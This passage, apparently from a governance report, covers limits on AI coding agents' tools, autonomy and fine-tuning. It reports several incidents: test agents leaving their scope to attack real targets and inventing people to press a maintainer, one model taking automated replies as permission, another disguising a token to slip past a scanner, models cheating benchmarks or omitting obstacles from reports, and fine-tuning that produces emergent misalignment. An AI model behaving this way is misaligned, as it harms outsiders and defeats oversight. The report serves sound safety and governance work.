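The deployer can always see a new tool, because the tool runs on the deployer's machines or under its accounts. But a programmer at the retailer might connect a server without telling anyone who has read the contract.

The developer has a more limited view of the model's tools and access. The model needs a list of tools to choose from, so the list normally arrives with the customer's request, and the developer could compare it with an approved list the same day. But a tool called "run_query" might connect to a test copy of a database in January and the live database in September, with the same name and description. The developer sees even less when the model has a command line, because a customer can give it new access by saving a password on the machine, without changing the list. A customer can also write software that treats the model's ordinary answers as commands,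 in which case there is no list. If the customer buys the model through a cloud company, the developer may see none of this.

A public *registry*, a directory of tools and their publishers, could help the developer find out what a tool is. But in February 2026 the official MCP registry was about a tenth of the size of Smithery, which supplied only 2,437 of the 19,388 servers in Stein's collection. A server also works without appearing in any registry, so the developer can't conclude anything from its absence. Public listings are more useful as an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI built the same connection into their own products in April and August 2025. A reviewer could likewise watch the listings for new tools that reach hospital systems.

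*Agent identifiers* would help the organisations that agents deal with. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an ID, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the ID to look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact when it malfunctions. If the ID also linked to the agent's operating scope, a payment company could turn away a coding agent approved only for T2, without relying on the developer or the customer to enforce the limit.

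In March 2026, Stein still described agent IDs as a scholarly proposal. Agents increasingly use websites built for people, where they are hard to tell apart from human visitors, so an agent without an ID can pass as a person. For IDs to work, services must be able to recognise agents and refuse those without one. Banks and payment companies look like the easiest place to start because they already check their customers' identities.

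### Agents that leave their scope

An AI agent can leave its scope on its own while trying to finish a job, even though nobody has changed its tools, users or purpose. By contrast, a drug is used off-label only when a doctor prescribes it that way, and an aircraft exceeds its limits because of its crew, the weather or a fault.

This happened in July 2026, when AISI was testing seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.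 AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Agents went out of scope in about 8 per cent of runs overall, but the rate differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), and Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine, out of 43 runs (21 per cent). The numbers are small, and AISI traces most of the 19 out-of-scope actions to a single sustained effort by one agent.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download what they needed. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also left their scope in runs with correct prompts. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet.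 The agents used a connection that the testers had given them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that they did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they ran.

In September, before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the problem was simply a poorly written limit. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. The filters were again off. AISI counted how often a model completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks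 despite being told not to* (2026). Even after AISI tightened the instructions to limit the agent to a list of local systems, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

So clearer wording doesn't reliably keep a model within its scope, and neither does having it ask permission if no person answers. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI's main caveat is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation.

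A written limit can also fail because it describes a barrier that doesn't exist. Anthropic reported four cases during hacking tests in which an outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Help Net Security lists a case from September, when Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

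### What a model's good record is worth

OpenAI has treated staying in scope as a condition for release. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The bank that reads the agent's summary each morning should therefore keep a log that the agent doesn't write.

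Test results for the same models can conflict. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra was much safer than Sol on this test but several times worse on AISI's. AISI counted completed attacks of one kind, whereas OpenAI counted departures from the scope. Astra may also have learned to handle the sort of situation that OpenAI tested without learning the general rule. A reviewer therefore shouldn't copy a figure like "0 per cent" into a certificate as if it were a property of the model.

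An agent can get a perfect score in the right test and still sometimes leave its scope. Suppose a reviewer gives the invented agent 300 tasks that it can finish only by leaving its scope, and it stays within it every time. An agent that leaves its scope in 1 per cent of such tasks would still get this result about one time in 20, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If customers' work produces 2,000 such tasks a month, the invented agent could still be leaving its scope about 20 times a month.

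### Limits the environment can enforce

The alternative is to build the limit into the agent's environment, so that it holds regardless of what the model does. Some limits are much easier to build this way than others.

| Limit | In the environment | In the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the copy | The agent's account can't write anywhere else | "Edit only these files" |
| Stay off the internet | The machine has no outside connection | "Do not go online" |
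| Leave live data alone | Nobody gives the agent a password | "Do not use the live database" |
| Avoid patient records | Possible only if the customer stores them elsewhere | "Stop if you see patient records" |
| Don't deceive people | No direct equivalent, but the agent can be cut off from outsiders | "Be honest" |

AISI concluded in its report that the environment should contain the model, and that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and will require a reason each time a test needs internet access. OpenAI made a similar choice when it cut off its most capable models' internet access before resuming their training.

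Environments fail too, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests did. AISI has warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. But people can check a barrier directly, for example with a program that tries to reach an outside address every hour. If the program succeeds, the barrier is broken. People can't check an instruction this way, because the only way to learn whether the agent will follow it is to watch the agent.

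Monitoring alone detects problems late. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July, but an alarm about unusual data transfers went off only on the last morning. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic searched old transcripts for other cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about the past, but the agents had already reached the internet.

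The strongest objection to hard barriers is that they make agents less useful, so customers will make exceptions to them. Programmers constantly download other people's code, so an agent with no internet connection would fail at many ordinary tasks. A list of approved sites is a compromise, but the sites must be chosen carefully, because GitHub would be on any programmer's list and is where AISI's agent posted its malicious code. It is better to let the agent download packages from a store the customer has copied in advance, with no way to send anything back.

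Environmental limits are also easiest to apply to narrow tools. A tool that transfers money poses an obvious danger, which the bank can limit by capping the amount. A browser is harder to limit because the same permission lets it download a needed file or malware. Half of downloads are now general-purpose tools, so the market is moving towards the tools that are hardest to limit individually, and these need a barrier around the whole machine.

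### A tool limit for the coding agent

For the invented agent, the limit might read:

- The agent works at level T2. It may read and edit files and run commands, but only inside a copy of the customer's code.
- The machine that holds the copy has no outside connection. Software packages come from a store that the customer fills, and the agent can only read from it.
- The copy contains no passwords, keys, payment details or live customer data.
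- The agent may use only the tools on an attached list, which gives each tool's publisher, version and the systems it reaches. A change to any of these counts as a new tool.
- The developer's software refuses any request that includes an unlisted tool. Customers who buy through a cloud company run the same check themselves and report the refusals monthly.
- A test program tries to reach an outside address every hour. If it gets through, the agent stops until someone has fixed the fault.
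- The machine, rather than the agent, records every blocked connection and every attempt to write outside the copy. The customer reports any such attempt to the developer within one working day.
- Access at T3 or T4 is an expansion, and the customer may not switch it on before a review.

The hourly test is included because of Anthropic's four incidents, and the machine's own log is included because of the reports that left out known obstacles. Blocked connections will usually be harmless, such as a package checking for updates when it starts, so the developer should expect many routine reports in the first month and a shorter list of exceptions after that.

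The retailer could keep most of what it wanted. The agent would prepare a new version of the shop's software in the copy, and an employee would install it with the release system the retailer's programmers already use. If the retailer also wants the agent to install it, the reviewer has to test the agent at T4 first, on a replica of the live servers, including what it does when an installation fails halfway through.

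## Limiting how far it acts alone

The bank in the invented example can leave the agent to work overnight without breaking any condition in the tool limit, because the agent edits the same sort of copy with the same tools as in January. But nobody sees a mistake until the morning, and by then the agent may have built eight hours of further work on it. The scope therefore also has to limit *autonomy*, roughly how much an agent does without a person taking part.

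A reviewer could write that limit as a role the person must keep, as one score in a wider profile of the agent, as a maximum task length, or as a list of actions that need approval. These options differ a lot in what an inspector could check.

### A role for the person

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment. For agents, it uses the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named for the user's role.

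| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it | Plans and decides everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Works on its share of a joint plan | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords |
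| 5 | Observer | Everything | Reads the log, uses the emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and that it needn't rise with the model's ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each step, while a simple one that does sums in the background all day has high autonomy. If they are right, a scope can hold the level of autonomy constant while the developer upgrades the model.

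An inspector could check much of this by using the product, including whether a user can take over the work and whether the agent waits for an answer before carrying on. Placing the invented agent on the scale is harder. In January it planned its steps and edited files on its own, as an agent at level 3 or 4 does, but no change took effect until a programmer accepted it, which is closer to level 1. Two inspectors could agree on all of that and still choose different levels, so the scope should describe the arrangement as well as give a level.

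The paper also proposes an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company would issue it. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher, and the issuer would run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, because either can change when the agent asks for help. The developer would then apply again, perhaps with a quicker review if the change was minor. This second application is recertification in the sense used here. The idea is at an early stage, and the paper reports no trial of it.

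The suggested test, an *assisted evaluation*, is the weak part. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a person gives more help each round, starting with approvals, then advice, then closer involvement, until the agent reaches that rate. The help it needed determines its level. This is a sensible way to learn how much help an agent needs, but it could mislead anyone enforcing a maximum level. An agent that never asks for help and gets half its tasks wrong would fail the first round, and could end up with a lower level than a better agent that also never asks for help.

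An inspector who wants to enforce a limit on how far an agent acts alone should give it a task that requires approval, leave its request unanswered, and see whether it waits. This test seems to matter, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated reply as permission in AISI's simulations.

### Autonomy as one score among four

The same level of autonomy can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

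- *Autonomy*: the capacity to act without outside direction or control
- *Efficacy*: the power to affect the surroundings, which depends on how much the agent can change and on whether it works in a simulation, through people or in the physical world
- *Goal complexity*: how far the agent can break an aim into smaller aims and balance them
- *Generality*: the range of tasks it can do

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy. Claude also scores 3 for efficacy, but AlphaGo scores only 1 because it can't affect anything outside a game. A Waymo car scores 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality.

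In the invented case, the bank raised the agent's autonomy without changing its efficacy, and the retailer did roughly the reverse. Leaving the agent unsupervised overnight on the retailer's live servers would be far riskier than doing so at tool level T2, so the reviewer should allow less autonomy as tool access rises.

An inspector could estimate efficacy from the list of tools, though with some difficulty, because the retailer's live servers don't fit any of the three kinds of environment. The agent acts on them without people in between, but they aren't physical objects. Goal complexity is even harder to inspect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating it from the length of the tasks an agent can do, compared with the time people need for them.

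They also note that new tools, memory or a new deployment can change an agent's profile even if the base model stays the same. They leave open the question of when one agent becomes a different agent, but they favour regular reappraisal for each deployment.

### Task length

The meaning of a limit such as "tasks of up to four hours" depends on how task length is measured. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and runs each model on the same tasks, normally six times each. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

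METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. "Four hours" in a scope could therefore mean work that takes a programmer four hours and the agent perhaps one, or four hours of elapsed time.

Suppose the reviewer means human working time. The next choice is how often the agent must succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 first measured 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

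p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give a b of about 0.58. On this curve, a reviewer who accepted a 50 per cent chance of success would allow tasks of nearly five hours, but one who required 95 per cent would have to stop at just under two minutes.

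The two-minute figure extrapolates the curve well past its reliable range. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for the systems, so difficulty rises much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

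A task's length is also a poor guide to whether the agent will succeed at it. METR found that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who kept to a two-hour limit could still give the agent a task it always gets wrong.

A model's measured time horizon can change even when the model does not. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the others. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, calculates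 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere from about two hours to more than eleven. These errors affected the trend much less, changing doubling times by less than 10 per cent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a worse problem because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

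| How METR counted the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was becoming harder.

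Work inside companies is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research task an AI can finish. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human intervention, and 35 per cent of four- to eight-hour ones. Success varied much more by type of work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those involving writing software to serve models.

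A scope written in METR's hours would therefore be nearly impossible to enforce. To check one disputed task, an inspector would have to hire programmers and time them, and the permitted number of hours could change whenever METR revised its tasks. A limit on clock time would be much easier to enforce because the agent's log records when each run started and stopped. But a faster model does more in the same 40 minutes, so the scope should also cap the number of actions.

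### Actions that need approval

The easiest kind of limit to inspect is a list of actions that the agent may take only with a person's approval. For example, an inspector can ask the agent to delete a database table and check whether the software blocks the deletion. The log can show who approved the request and how long they took.

Writing the list is harder, because it has to separate consequential actions from routine ones in advance. A command that deletes a temporary file may look the same as one that deletes the only copy of a customer's settings. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to proceed can be about as risky as one that needs none.

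### How autonomy grows without a new model

Customers can give an agent more freedom even if the developer changes nothing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic measured *turns*, each of which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

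The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust, their projects and the product itself also contributed. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled within weeks.

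| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Newer users are those with fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around 10 in the second. The 40 per cent figure is for users with about 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a gradual build-up of trust. Some of it may be selection, since people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

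An average run length would not have shown any of this, because the median stayed the same while the longest runs nearly doubled. A customer can also expand an agent's use by turning on new features, even if every action still comes from the approved list. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a software engineer's guide, lists modes in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that repeat a task, run it in the background, start it on a schedule or divide it among several agents.

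Anthropic could measure turns because it runs Claude Code itself. For customers who connect their own software through the API, it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. So it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude judge in context whether a person was involved in each one. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The developer of the invented agent would have the same problem at the bank, where the loop runs on the bank's machines.

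Data from the customer's side can fill the gap. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, a company outside the AI laboratories, measures turns from the activity data that Claude Code produces on the user's side, counting each turn as the work between two human inputs. The developer could require its customers to keep the same data.

### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring approval is no safeguard if the person always agrees. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for agents at level 4. People who lose interest approve with less care, and a badly behaved agent might gradually persuade them to accept riskier actions.

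The number of approval requests is a large part of the problem. If the invented agent asks for approval 400 times a day and a careful check takes two minutes, the checks would take more than 13 hours a day. A programmer with that many requests will skim them or try to turn them off.

Anthropic's figures show that people use that setting more as they gain experience. On the API, human involvement fell from 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones, where there are more steps to approve and usually more that can go wrong. This is indirect evidence of fatigue, because Anthropic did not measure how carefully people read the actions they approved.

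Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks they should ask whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Although Anthropic sells the agent and gains from less friction, user behavior supports its conclusion. Experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt nearly twice as often.

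Interrupting is a weak substitute in other ways too. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical context (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). They were mostly trying to get the work done properly, so we can't tell from this how often they would catch a dangerous step. Programmers can also test the agent's output, as Anthropic notes, but a lawyer or a doctor often can't do so as easily. Nobody at the bank will be there to interrupt the agent at three in the morning.

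Requiring approval for a short list of irreversible actions seems the best limit. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the API actions were irreversible. At that rate, 400 actions a day would include about three such actions, and a programmer has time to read three requests properly.

The developer can also test whether programmers notice faults in the changes they approve, by planting faulty changes among the real ones and withdrawing any that a programmer accepts. If a programmer must catch at least 16 of 20 planted faults to pass, someone who notices only half the faults would pass less than 1 per cent of the time, while someone who notices 90 per cent would pass about 96 per cent of the time. Programmers may resent the test, so the customer should tell them beforehand.

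### When OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI had to review a system again in 2026 because the system could work alone for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a barrier in their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way out to publish a result it had been told to post only on Slack. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

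In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. A person who approves one step at a time can miss this kind of danger because each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had been worse at this on long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious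 circumvention in the several weeks before it published.

OpenAI gave no catch rate, judged the severity itself, and warned that the replays could not reproduce the original runs exactly. The monitor also relies on another approval step, because the user it alerts can decide that the alarm is false and let the model continue.

Still, this was a real recertification, with a pause, new evidence and a narrower permission at the end, but a series of incidents triggered it. OpenAI now says tests should reflect the length of the runs people use. A scope that capped runs at the longest one tested would have required the new review before anyone used the model for longer runs.

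### An autonomy limit for the coding agent

Suppose that the longest run in the January tests, from one human input to the next, lasted 40 minutes and included 120 actions. The limit for the invented agent might read:

- A run may last 40 minutes or 120 actions, whichever comes first, counting the work of any helper agents. The agent then stops until a programmer has looked at the result.
- Inside the copy, the agent may edit files and run tests without asking. It must ask before it deletes a file that it did not create, changes the structure of a database, adds a software package or alters a test.
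- If nobody answers, the agent waits. Each approval requires the named programmer to touch a security key, so that a script can't send it.
- The agent may not start a run that builds on changes nobody has accepted.
- A person may queue up to five separate tasks, each in its own copy. The agent may not add tasks to the queue.
- Customers can't turn approvals off. Scheduled and repeating runs are expansions and need a review first.
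- Every quarter, the developer plants 20 faults among the changes that each programmer checks. Anyone who catches fewer than 16 stops approving changes until they have passed a second round.
- Every month, the developer reports the longest runs and the typical time between showing a change and receiving an approval.

The rule about tests exists because of GPT-5.6 Sol, since an agent that can edit the tests can make bad work pass. The cap of five tasks keeps the morning's reading manageable.

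The bank could queue five unrelated jobs before its staff go home and have a programmer check them in the first hour of the next day, but it could not let the agent build on its own work through the night. To approve that, the reviewer would have to test the agent in eight-hour runs, with a monitor that follows each whole run, and check whether, in the eighth hour, the agent still obeys an instruction from the first.

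## Limiting fine-tuning and access to the weights

The limits on uses, tools and autonomy all depend on customers running the network the reviewer tested in January. Suppose the retailer wants code in its own style and has the network fine-tuned on ten years of its software. The agent keeps the same instructions, filters and tools, but no reviewer has tested the fine-tuned network.

### Who sees a fine-tuning job

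A customer can fine-tune a closed model only through the developer's API. The customer uploads a file of sample requests with the answers it wants, and the developer's machines train the model on them. Often the training leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The customer can use this private version of the model but never holds its parameters. With open weights, the customer downloads the parameters and trains them on its own or rented machines.

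| | Through the developer's API | On open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the training data | Customer and developer | Customer only |
| Who knows that the job took place | Customer and developer | Customer only |
| Who can test the result before use | Either | Customer only |
| Who can switch the result off | Either | Customer only |

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but it doesn't specify when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Systemic risk* is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, which the law presumes once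 training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used computing power "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

Developers often keep that figure secret. If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate it, a fallback applies:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
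- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations

A modifier whose change exceeds the threshold has to document only that change and the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

The rule is different for the original developer. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and anything the developer does to it afterwards "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The law firm Orrick, comparing the draft and final texts in *EU Commission* (2025), notes that the compute threshold applies only to downstream companies. The original developer could therefore use more compute on later training than on the original run, and the result would still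 legally be the same model. Developers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing them throughout the lifecycle, and an EU code of practice sets out when they must repeat the assessment.

It isn't obvious who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. A footnote in the guidelines leaves this to be assessed case by case but suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. On that reading, the retailer's version would still be the developer's model, and the developer would remain responsible for it. That seems right, since the retailer can't inspect the network. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines both terms but leaves open when a modification is large enough to create a new model.

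### How far an ordinary job falls below the threshold

The guidelines include an approximate formula for the training compute of large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose a customer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens and goes through them three times:

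6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is about 260,000 times higher. Even the lower fallback is about 2,600 times higher.

The Commission also shows how to estimate compute from hardware. With the chip speed and utilisation in one of its examples, the customer's job would take about seven hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, while reaching the threshold would take about 1.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the job would cost $21 and reaching the threshold would cost $5.6 million. To reach it, the customer would have to process about 8 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as a 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's annex processed in all its training.

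The European Commission knows that few modifications will meet its criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. In its answers to common questions, it explains that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The high threshold works well for its purpose, which is to spare small companies the duties of a model developer. As a trigger for recertification, though, it would exempt almost every fine-tuning job. The Commission also argues that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the effects of smaller modifications are easier to foresee, which is doubtful.

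### What a few thousand examples can change

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, the assistant answered a request with code that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans, which would have been hard to foresee. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

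The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of such answers at about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1. The researchers chose the questions, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Still, the more capable model was more susceptible, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a fine-tuning recipe that is safe on one model will be safe on the next.

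The training took very little computing power. If each example had 500 tokens, one pass through all 6,000 would take a 70-billion-parameter model about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 2.6-millionth of the EU threshold for models with systemic risk. (OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size.)

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that two comparison sets had no such effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the requests presented as educational. The harm therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant as well as on the code, so a scanner that looked only for security holes would not distinguish the harmful file from the educational one.

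Later researchers reproduced the effect with other data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model of the size in the worked example, on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering, which adds a fixed signal to the network's internal activity while it runs, raised the honesty score above its original level but left more than 20 per cent of answers misaligned.

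The same survey reports that nine very small adapters were enough to misalign a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers extracted a single direction in the network's internal activity that produced the misalignment. Adding that direction to the normal model made up to 50 per cent of its answers misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model eliminated the misalignment. A developer might eventually be able to check each customer's version for such a direction. The survey also cites cases in which misalignment came from accidentally contaminated data, or from a model that learned to cheat in realistic training.

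The retailer's archive could cause the same problem by accident, because ten years of web software will contain unlabelled security holes. But most of its code is probably sound, so the effect should be weaker than in an experiment where nearly every example was bad.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's results without making it hostile. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical company that regularly retrains its recruiting software on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software may start to treat demographic groups differently. CERRE considers it unclear whether this would count as a substantial modification under the Act.

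### What a compute trigger misses

A threshold on the compute or data used for fine-tuning is easy to measure. However, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that a data threshold would miss small fine-tuning jobs that still raise the risk, such as those that remove a model's safeguards. Companies could also stop just below a threshold or restructure a job to use less compute.

The EU guidelines leave another gap because they don't count the compute that trained the stronger model in *distillation*, where a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. A customer could therefore use little compute to pass on abilities that took a lot of compute to develop. Compressing a network, for example by storing its parameters less precisely, also changes its behaviour with little or no training.

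For the coding agent, the sensible trigger is any fine-tuning at all. What should vary is the amount of testing.

### Testing every fine-tuned version

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, compares measuring a modified model's change in behaviour directly with predicting it from facts about the modification, such as its compute and data. Prediction generally takes fewer resources, but it needs experiments that link those facts to changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

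For direct measurement, they favour scoring both versions on a few broad abilities and adding up the differences:

d = Σᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

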